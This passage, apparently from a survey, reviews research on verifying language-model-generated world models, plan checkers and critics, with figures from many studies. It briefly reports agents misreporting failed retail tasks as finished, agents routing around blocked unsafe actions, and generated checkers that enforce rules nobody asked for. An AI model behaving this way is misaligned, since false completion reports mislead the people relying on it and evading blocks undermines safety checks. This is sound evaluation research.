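Without a reference model, developers often rely on an acceptance gate, a set of tests that a generated model must pass before anyone uses it. The gate in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* used syntax checks, trial runs and invariant tests. It accepted every program that a weak language model with three billion parameters wrote, although none was right in all branches of the rules. The tests still raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with accepting programs blindly.

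Replaying recorded runs is a stricter test, but a program can pass it without containing any rules. A simple memoriser stored 10,000 observed transitions and answered each question using the most similar one. It reproduced all eight test runs exactly but was right on only 30% of questions chosen to cover every branch of the rules.

Another option is to generate several programs and look for disagreements. With 30 programs and 30 test questions each, the majority answer was always correct, so every disagreement with it exposed a real error. The researchers warn that this stops working when most programs misread the same ambiguous rule. Djaffal and colleagues' game programs often agreed with each other but not with the reference, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

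### Rules that random tests rarely trigger

Many gates compare a generated program with the real environment on randomly chosen actions. Aguilar Martín calculated how often such a gate misses a rule, using a five-by-five chess variant with one added rule. If a game reaches 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the player with more pieces wins. A program without this rule treats such a game as a draw.

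Let *r* be the probability that the rule decides a random game. Aguilar Martín calls *r* the rarity, although a low value means a rare rule. The calculation takes a few steps:

- A single random game fails to reveal the missing rule with probability 1 − r.
- If the games are independent, all N of them fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)^N.
- In that case the gate accepts the program, and the missing rule costs its user some amount κ, measured here in win rate.
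- If any game reveals the rule, the gate rejects the program and the rule costs nothing.

The expected harm is therefore

κ · (1 − r)^N

In 3,000 random games, the rule decided about 2.5%. It decided roughly half of the games between competent players, who survive long enough to reach the limit. The cost κ was about 9 percentage points, which gives the following values:

| Random games in the gate | Chance of missing the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
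|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 5.5 points |
| 40 | 36% | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7 points |
| 180 | 1% | 0.1 points |

The number of games needed grows in proportion to the rule's rarity. The gate would need about 3,000 random games to have a 95% chance of catching a rule that decides one game in a thousand.

Aguilar Martín measured κ by matching a player that searched with the incomplete rules against one with the true rules. The first player won 40.4% of the time, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both had the true rules. The first player's model was right in more than 98% of the states it visited, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

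That player's rules were written by hand so that only the one rule was missing. Programs that a language model wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Nine of 20 passed a gate of 40 sampled games, and players using those nine won 34.5% of the time. The nine programs probably had other small faults as well. The gate accepted a program only when the missing rule had decided none of the sampled games.

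With the complete rules in the prompt, all 20 programs passed and their players won 47.1% of the time. The language model could write the rule once somebody had stated it, but it didn't work the rule out from examples, even when Aguilar Martín supplied 54 real transitions that demonstrated it. So even if a gate catches the omission, the user may still have to find out what is missing and add it to the description.

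The formula leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that a rejected program does no harm. It also treats κ as fixed, which was roughly true in this game but may not be in others.

### Testing where good plans go

The same problem would arise in a kitchen, where a robot that chose actions at random would almost never get a dish ready for the oven. Random tests would therefore rarely check the model's rules for ovens, but testing with plans for baking a cake would check them every time.

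Aguilar Martín built an extreme case, a game called Beacon. Each of two players must make eight correct moves, choosing between two options each time, and any mistake loses the game immediately. At the end, each player guesses a hidden fact about the other, which the other's moves have revealed. Random players reach the end in one game out of 65,536, while competent players always do. Aguilar Martín took a correct program and reversed its answer to the final question. The altered program passed all 8,156 checks in a test of 2,000 random games, but a player using it lost every match.

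Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by competent players was enough to expose the error. The gate found four mismatches and rejected the program. The competent players have to use the true rules, because a faulty program might keep them from reaching the states where it is wrong.

Beacon is an artificial game, designed so that one good playthrough reaches everything important. A real kitchen would need many more runs. But the principle suits plan checking well, because the plans people want to check are a sample of the situations where the model has to be right. A verdict on a plan can be wrong only if the plan passes through a state where the model and the world differ. For example, a domain model may be wrong about ovens and still give correct verdicts on every plan for fetching a cup.

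This also makes it possible to put a limit on the risk. Suppose a tester draws N new plans and compares the model with the world at every step, and finds no mismatch. Using an argument that Aguilar Martín gives for games, the tester can then say with confidence 1 − δ that at most a share

ln(1/δ) / N

of future plans will run into an error. At 95% confidence, this is about 3% after 100 plans and 1% after 300. The future plans must come from the same source as the test plans, and the model must be finished before the tester draws them. If a mismatch leads to a correction, the next test needs new plans.

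Tests can also target the remaining uncertainty. In one experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a program had to identify which of 108 candidate sets of rules governed a simulated software project. One rule linked new bugs to the amount of unfinished technical work, and in some versions it had no visible effect until a lot of that work had built up. Random actions rarely built up that much work and never identified the rules in two of the five cases. Choosing the action that would best separate the remaining candidates identified the rules in all five, after 11 transitions on average.

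### Tests that never raise a false alarm

All of these comparisons need the true rules or a real environment. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed tests that need neither. Their subject is optimisation, for example finding the cheapest mix of vans and trucks for a delivery company, where language models turn a written problem into equations. The tests change a number from the problem, solve the equations again and look at how the answer moves:

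- Raising a limit, such as the budget, must not make the best solution worse.
- Setting all delivery requirements to zero must bring the cost down to zero, if the problem has no fixed costs.
- Making vans absurdly expensive must give the same result as having no vans.
- Exchanging all the numbers of two interchangeable products must leave the result unchanged.

Li and Hai prove that a correct model can't fail any of these tests, so a failure shows that the model is wrong. The tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An older method drastically cuts a limit and reports an error if the result changes by less than 5%. It flagged 54.9% of the same models, many of which had limits that didn't affect the result. For instance, if the best solution uses no vans, taking the vans away changes nothing.

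When Li and Hai inserted errors into correct models, the tests caught 56.1% of the main types of error. The tests also caught 40.4% of the faulty models that still gave the right answer, which a comparison of answers would have passed.

Li and Hai prove which errors such tests cannot detect. No test of this kind will detect that a model multiplies the whole objective by ten, though the best decision stays the same. An invented limit of 500 trips also goes undetected if no test requires that many. A model that mixes up minutes and hours for one quantity still gives answers that move in the right direction, so only the exchange test can reveal the error, and only if the quantity belongs to a product with an interchangeable partner.

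The guarantee against false alarms also depends on knowing what each number means. In practice, a language model has to identify the limits, costs and requirements in the text, and a correct model can fail the test if the language model mistakes one for another. Li and Hai examined 155 alarms about models that had given the right answer. Only 23% were caused by a real defect, and most of the others came from mislabelled numbers.

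Landmarks, the facts or actions that must occur in every valid plan, allow a similar test in planning. If a planner finds a way to fetch a cup from a closed cupboard without opening the cupboard, the domain model is wrong, and no reference model is needed to show it. A model that passes may still have other errors, such as letting a one-armed robot carry ten cups at once.

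## What generated checks catch, and what happens after a rejection

The most direct way to test a generated check is to run it on plans known to be good or bad and count the false acceptances and false rejections. Researchers have rarely done this for classical plans, so several of the figures below come from checks on code, mathematics and customer-service tasks. Low error rates are not enough for a user, because a correct rejection still leaves the robot without a plan.

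### Translating each plan for a model checker

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on plans from PlanBench, a collection of textbook planning tasks. Each language model translated a task and a plan from English into the input language of NuSMV. NuSMV is a model checker, a program that searches a system description for any run that violates a stated property.

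The description is a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, the initial states, the allowed transitions between states, and a label for each state that lists the facts true in it. The property is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic. F *p* means that *p* holds at some point, G *p* means that *p* always holds, X *p* means that *p* holds in the next state, and *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* does.

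A variable called "stage" makes the actions happen in the plan's order. For the four-step cup plan, part of the translation might look like this:

```
next(holding_cup) := case
    stage = s1 & at_cupboard & cupboard_open
      & cup_in_cupboard & hand_empty : TRUE;
    stage = s3 & at_table : FALSE;
    TRUE : holding_cup;
  esac;

LTLSPEC F (cup_on_table)
```

At stage s1 the robot tries to take the cup, which succeeds only if all four preconditions are true. The cupboard is closed, so the robot never holds the cup, the cup never reaches the table, and NuSMV reports that the property fails.

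Since the stage variable fixes the order, NuSMV has only one run to examine, and it does roughly what VAL does. But this kind of translation can be more lenient than VAL. If a precondition fails, the update doesn't happen and the run continues, so a plan with an impossible but unnecessary step can pass. The formula F(goal) also only requires the goal to hold at some point. A plan that puts the cup on the table and then takes it away would pass, but F(G(goal)) would reject it.

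In the results, precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that the check accepts. A case is undecided if NuSMV can't read the translation. Ramani and colleagues left these cases out of the other three columns.

| Method | Undecided | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV decides | 34.6% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 52.1% |
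| GPT-4o judges the plan directly | 0% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV decides | 6.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 judges the plan directly | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Both language models did better without the model checker. With GPT-4o's translations, the verdicts were little better than chance. With GPT-5's translations, the figures imply that the check accepted about 0.7% of invalid plans and rejected 6.7% of valid ones. If undecided plans count as rejected, about 13% of valid plans fail the check.

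Ramani and colleagues still see value in formal verification, because a language model's direct judgment offers no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee covers only the translation, and they found cases where GPT-5's translation passed without fully reflecting the original plan. GPT-5 also wrote a new model for every plan, so there was no domain model that an expert could correct once and then use for years. The textbook tasks may also have favoured direct judging, since GPT-5 probably knew their rules well.

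### Checks written for one task

A language model can also write the check before anyone has attempted the task. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, in which GPT-4.1 splits a task into subtasks and writes tests for each result. Some tests are short Python programs and others are English instructions for a language model. The weaker GPT-4o mini then does the subtasks, and each result must pass all of its tests. The researchers compared this with a generic check, in which GPT-4o mini judged each result using only the subtask's instructions.

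| Dataset | False acceptances, GPT-4.1's tests | False rejections, GPT-4.1's tests | False acceptances, generic check | False rejections, generic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 21.2% | 4.8% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 2.1% | 18.6% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (longer programs) | 23.0% | 21.6% | 71.6% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.4% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 1.8% |
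| Olympiads (competition maths) | 55.4% | 1.0% | 65.4% | 1.4% |

These percentages appear to be shares of all tasks, which makes some of them worse than they look. BigCodeBench-Hard has 74 tasks, so 71.6% is 53 tasks. The system with the generic check solved the other 21, so the check approved every wrong program. GPT-4.1's tests were much stricter and rejected 16 correct programs. VeriMAP solved only 30 tasks, so that seems to be more than half of the correct programs.

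VeriMAP ran an average of 14 Python tests on each of these tasks and rejected any program that failed even one. If every test had an independent 2% chance of failing a correct program, 14 tests would reject 25% of correct programs. In competition maths the tests had the opposite problem and accepted most wrong answers, probably because recognising a right answer often takes as much work as finding it.

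GPT-4.1's tests still improved the results. VeriMAP makes a new plan after repeated failures, which raised its success rate on BigCodeBench-Hard from 31% to 41%. With the generic check, the success rate stayed at 28% even with replanning, because a check that approves everything never triggers a new attempt.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with newer models. It gave 19 language models 222 tasks for software agents, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug. For each task, the models had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one, rather than do the task themselves. It then ran these checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, including valid ones that took an unusual route and invalid ones designed to fool a checker.

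GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its checkers accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones. Across all 19 models, the checkers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. On tasks where success depends on the state of an environment, which are the most like planning, the checkers accepted only 28% of valid solutions on average.

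Most false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything, and they accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections. The remaining checkers hardly ever rejected a valid solution. If the user has a known good solution, running each checker on it would therefore identify the checkers that cause most false rejections.

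The faulty checkers often enforced a rule that wasn't part of the task. One checker for a bank task had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query about past disputes, and it rejected all nine valid solutions. Another counted a customer's office items with a list of keywords that didn't include headphones. The agents tested their checkers, but some tested them only on solutions that the unnecessary rule allowed. Others submitted checkers that had never accepted a solution, in some cases after using up their 20 trial runs.

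Generated domain models tend to be too permissive, probably in part because a model too strict to yield any plan gets revised. The agents in VerifierBench, by contrast, could submit a checker that had never accepted anything.

### Returning the fault to the language model

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a general scheme for using such checks, which they call LLM-Modulo:

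1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. Several critics check it. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether the plan is correct, and soft critics judge matters such as style or the user's preferences.
3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt.
4. The language model proposes another plan, until all hard critics accept one or the attempts run out.

With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, compared with 34% in a single attempt. It solved 70% of Logistics tasks, but only about 10% of Blocksworld tasks with misleading names. VAL's feedback was just as accurate on the misleadingly named tasks, but GPT-4 rarely proposed anything close to a working plan.

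Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tried the loop on four kinds of scheduling with up to ten rounds. GPT-4o's results were as follows:

| Task | One attempt | With critics |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Meeting friends across a city | 49.1% | 59.8% |
| Finding a time in shared calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% |

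The researchers used the benchmarks' own scoring code as the critics, so any plan the critics accepted counted as correct. The gains therefore show how much a perfect check helped planners of that time. An imperfect check would have rejected some good plans and ended the loop early by accepting some bad ones.

On the calendar task, GPT-4o mini did worse when the prompt only asked for another time, but feedback on the first fault helped about as much as feedback on all of them. Asking for several schedules in each round had a larger effect than changing the feedback, raising success from 61.6% to 87.4%. Much of the loop's benefit may therefore come from having more attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one. The critics' feedback can still help if it narrows the choice. When the researchers removed accommodation that the critics had already ruled out, GPT-4o's success on travel itineraries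 rose from 21.1% to 36.1%.

Feedback during execution doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) validated every plan and action against a hidden PDDL model. When the agents acted step by step instead of submitting a full plan, success fell for every language model, to at most 40%. Acting step by step shouldn't have been harder, since an agent could always have written the full plan first and then carried it out.

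### Critics that a language model writes

The critics in these scheduling experiments were handwritten, but a language model can write them too. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, used critics to raise GPT-4-Turbo's success rate on travel itineraries from 4.4% to 20.6%. They then had GPT-4-Turbo write eight of the critics, including those for budget, room type and variety of restaurants. After small fixes, mostly to syntax and function calls, the generated critics worked as well as the handwritten ones.

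The researchers don't report how many plans they compared or whether any verdicts differed. GPT-4-Turbo also had an easier task than the agents in VerifierBench, because its prompt gave the purpose of each critic and listed the available data. It had to turn a known rule into code, but didn't have to work out which rules a good itinerary must follow, which is where GPT-6 Astra's checkers often went wrong.

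Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, use a strong language model to turn a policy document, such as a telecom company's instructions for its support agents, into checks. For some checks, the model also writes a proof in Lean that the code matches a formal statement of the rule. A person then has to compare only that statement with the policy. This comparison is still essential, because the proof can hold even if the statement leaves out an exception.

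One system runs the checks while the model is still reasoning. At intervals, a copy of the model writes out the current state for the checks to examine. If they find a fault, the system discards the text after that point, adds a description of the fault, and resumes from there. After too many failed corrections, it returns no solution. On telecom tasks, Qwen3-30B's success rate rose from 32% to 87%. *SafeInferCom* (2026) points out that a model that keeps reasoning can replace a valid plan with a faulty one before the valid plan is checked, so early checks may also save good plans.

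A check that only blocks bad results achieves much less. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a final check for agents that carry out retail tasks. The check rejected 83 of 137 failed runs and 16 of 92 correct ones. Agents presented a failure as finished in 21% of runs with the check and 58% without it, but they succeeded about equally often, in 40% and 38% of runs. Dantas and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes.

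### Repairs that need no language model

Some rejections contain enough information to repair the plan. If a plan is rejected because a cupboard is closed, and only one action opens cupboards, a program can insert that action itself. GAVEL, the checker by Wang and colleagues that makes household robots close what they open, repairs plans this way.

GAVEL steps through the plan until it finds a fault. If the robot is too far from an object, GAVEL adds a step to move it there. If the object is in a closed container, GAVEL adds steps to go to the container and open it. If the plan leaves the container open, GAVEL adds a step to close it. Because one repair can undo another, GAVEL rechecks the plan after every edit and stops if it reaches a version it has already tried. The language model receives only the faults that remain, and it can make at most five proposals in total.

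Wang and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on 100 household tasks, with reference plans of 8 to 17 actions:

| Method | Success, Qwen3-4B | Success, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One plan without a check | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| All faults returned to the language model | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Automatic repair only | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Automatic repair, remaining faults returned | 88.8% | 91.8% |

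For Qwen3-8B, repairing the plan automatically worked as well as returning every fault to the model, and took one model call per task instead of 2.7. The two methods fixed partly different faults, so combining them worked best, with 1.5 calls per task.

The researchers supplied the most important part of the world model, the preconditions and effects of the nine actions, along with the safety rules and the floor plans. Small trained models supplied the rest by extracting the relevant objects and the goal from the instruction and estimating which room an unseen object was in. GAVEL is therefore strong evidence that repair works with a good world model, but it doesn't test whether a language model could write the action rules. The simulator that scored the plans used the same nine actions, so the world model probably matched the test world closely.

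Automatic repair could make some plans worse when it relies on a generated world model. If the world model wrongly requires the robot's hand to be empty for every trip, the repair program might make the robot put down the cup it is supposed to carry to the table. A language model given the same error message might recognise the requirement as odd.

Stronger planners gained about as much as weaker ones. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GAVEL raised the success rate from 24.6% to 99.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.6% to 99.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 23.6% to 89.2% for the weaker Qwen3-8B. Planning time hardly changed for the two stronger models, so the program must have made nearly all the repairs without calling the language model again.

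A single forgotten trip or door left open fails the whole instruction, which helps explain why scores were low without GAVEL even though GPT-5 had already written valid plans with hundreds of steps in competition domains. With about four tasks per instruction, a planner that got each task right 70% of the time would finish only 24% of the instructions.

### Planning with the model instead of checking with it

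Anyone who has a domain model could give it to a classical planner instead of using a language model's plans. On Guan and colleagues' household tasks, the classical planner Fast Downward solved 95% with the same domain model that helped GPT-4 solve 48%. Kambhampati and colleagues, who favour checking, concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve.

The argument is strongest when the domain model is right. If the model is flawed, a planner that uses it may do worse than a language model whose plans are checked against it. Suppose the "take" action lacks the condition that the cupboard be open. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will always leave out "open" to save a step, so the four-step plan it returns for the cup will always fail. A language model that plans from general knowledge might leave out that step one time in ten. The flawed check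 would pass all its plans, and 90% of them would work.

A language model's plan that passes a check has to agree with both the language model's knowledge and the domain model, while a planner's plan has to agree only with the domain model. The additional requirement helps protect against errors in the domain model, but less so if the same language model wrote both the plan and the domain model and repeated its mistake. Still, the nine failing plans that Laule and colleagues got from PDDLCoder show that a planner can find a plan that is valid in a generated domain but doesn't work in the world.

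Some wishes are also hard to express in a domain model. A traveller may want varied restaurants and a relaxed pace, and a planner needs all of these in one notation. Critics are easier to combine, because one can be a PDDL model, another a Python function and a third a person. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to planning at NASA, where several people and programs each confirm that they found no problem with a plan.

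Wang and colleagues tested a planner that can't express some goals. It compares the current positions of objects with the desired ones and moves whatever is in the wrong place. It completed 60.2% of 500 instructions and failed on exactly those that required something to be cooked, washed or dried. This is weak evidence about classical planners in general. The researchers didn't test a classical planner with GAVEL's own action rules, but those rules include what appliances do, so such a planner could probably have worked out that a dirty plate has to go through the dishwasher.

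Searching for a plan can also take too long. Scorpion Maidu left 126 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks unsolved after half an hour each, and Fast Downward failed on two problems about a tidying robot in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025). When a language model finds a plan for such a problem, VAL can confirm it without searching. A user with enough computing time can run both a classical planner and a language model, then check any plan they return.

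Sometimes the person with the domain model doesn't control how the plan is made. A warehouse might receive its robots' plans from a supplier's software, or a nurse might write a plan by hand. A planner could produce an alternative, but the warehouse would still need to know whether the plan it received will work.

### What stronger planners change

As planners improve, a larger share of a check's rejections are mistaken. If 95% of plans are good, only 44% of the rejections would be correct for a check with the error rates of GPT-5's NuSMV translations. With the error rates of GPT-6 Astra's checkers in VerifierBench, this would fall to 13%. It would therefore be better to look at the reason for a rejection before revising the plan. A person or a simulator can often quickly determine whether the world really requires the precondition that VAL reports.

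Strong language models can also check textbook plans without a formal model. GPT-5's direct verdicts were more accurate than those based on its translations. A generated model is probably more useful when it contains something the planner doesn't know or tends to overlook, such as the limits of a particular robot. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 75 percentage points from nine action definitions and a few safety rules because many of its plans broke them.

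The same progress should make generated models better. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of translations that NuSMV couldn't read fell from 34.6% to 6.9%. Yet only 8 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 27 game models matched the reference in Djaffal and colleagues' test, so writing a faithful model is still difficult without revision. A useful experiment would repeat GAVEL's tests with action rules written by a language model. If success stayed near 99%, handwritten rules would be unnecessary for such tasks.

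### Which errors a generated model catches

A check's value also depends on what kind of mistake the planner makes. Preconditions in the domain model catch some ordering errors, such as trying to take a cup before opening the cupboard. But the model can't catch a plan that mashes a potato before heating it, because no precondition forbids this. A user who wants the potato heated first has to add a rule, such as (¬mashed) U heated in temporal logic.

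Bhat and colleagues generate checks for rules about the order of actions, such as a rule that a support agent must verify certain things before changing a customer's data plan. They report that agents followed the policy more often with these checks. The rise from 32% to 87% is weaker evidence that agents followed the required order, because the benchmark counts a task as solved even if the agent skipped the verification.

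Missing facts about the world are harder to catch. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that a safety filter can block only the violations its model can predict. For example, if neither the plan nor the domain model accounts for contamination, the check won't stop a robot from serving contaminated salad.

A check can also accept a wrong plan because the goal was misread, even if the domain model is perfect. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models handwritten domains and 90 goals in plain English, many of them from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Most errors were about whether a goal could be expressed, and each model wrote a PDDL goal for two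 to four of those that could not.

If a user asks for a clean cup on the table but the domain has no fact for "clean", a language model may drop the word and give VAL a goal that a dirty cup can also meet. The error is easier to catch if the planner works from the original English, because its plan may then differ from what the formal goal requires. In GAVEL's test with 500 instructions, most of the 38 remaining failures also arose before planning, including 21 in which the system extracted the wrong objects from the instruction.

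The evidence is uneven across types of error. Ramani and colleagues don't separate unmet preconditions from unmet goals, and much of the other evidence comes from handwritten models or from tests of the models themselves.

| Error in the plan | Does a generated model catch it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet precondition | Usually, if the model includes the precondition | With GPT-5's translations, NuSMV accepted about 0.7% of invalid textbook plans. In new domains, Tantakoun and colleagues often found preconditions missing. |
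| Unmet goal | Yes, if the formal goal is right and the check looks at the final state | This follows from how VAL works. The NuSMV study gives no separate figure, and its formula can pass a goal that the plan later undoes. |
| Broken ordering | Yes, if preconditions enforce the order; otherwise only with an additional rule | VAL catches wrong orders in Blocksworld. For policy rules, Bhat and colleagues report better compliance with generated checks. |
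| Missing real-world fact | Only if the model contains the fact that the plan ignores | In Lu and colleagues' kitchen, half of the GPT-5.4 plans whose steps could all be done had a latent failure. Nine PDDLCoder plans were valid in the generated domain and failed in the simulator. |
| Misread goal | No, if the plan and the check share the misreading | Balyo and colleagues found errors in 4% to 8% of goal translations, even with handwritten domains. |
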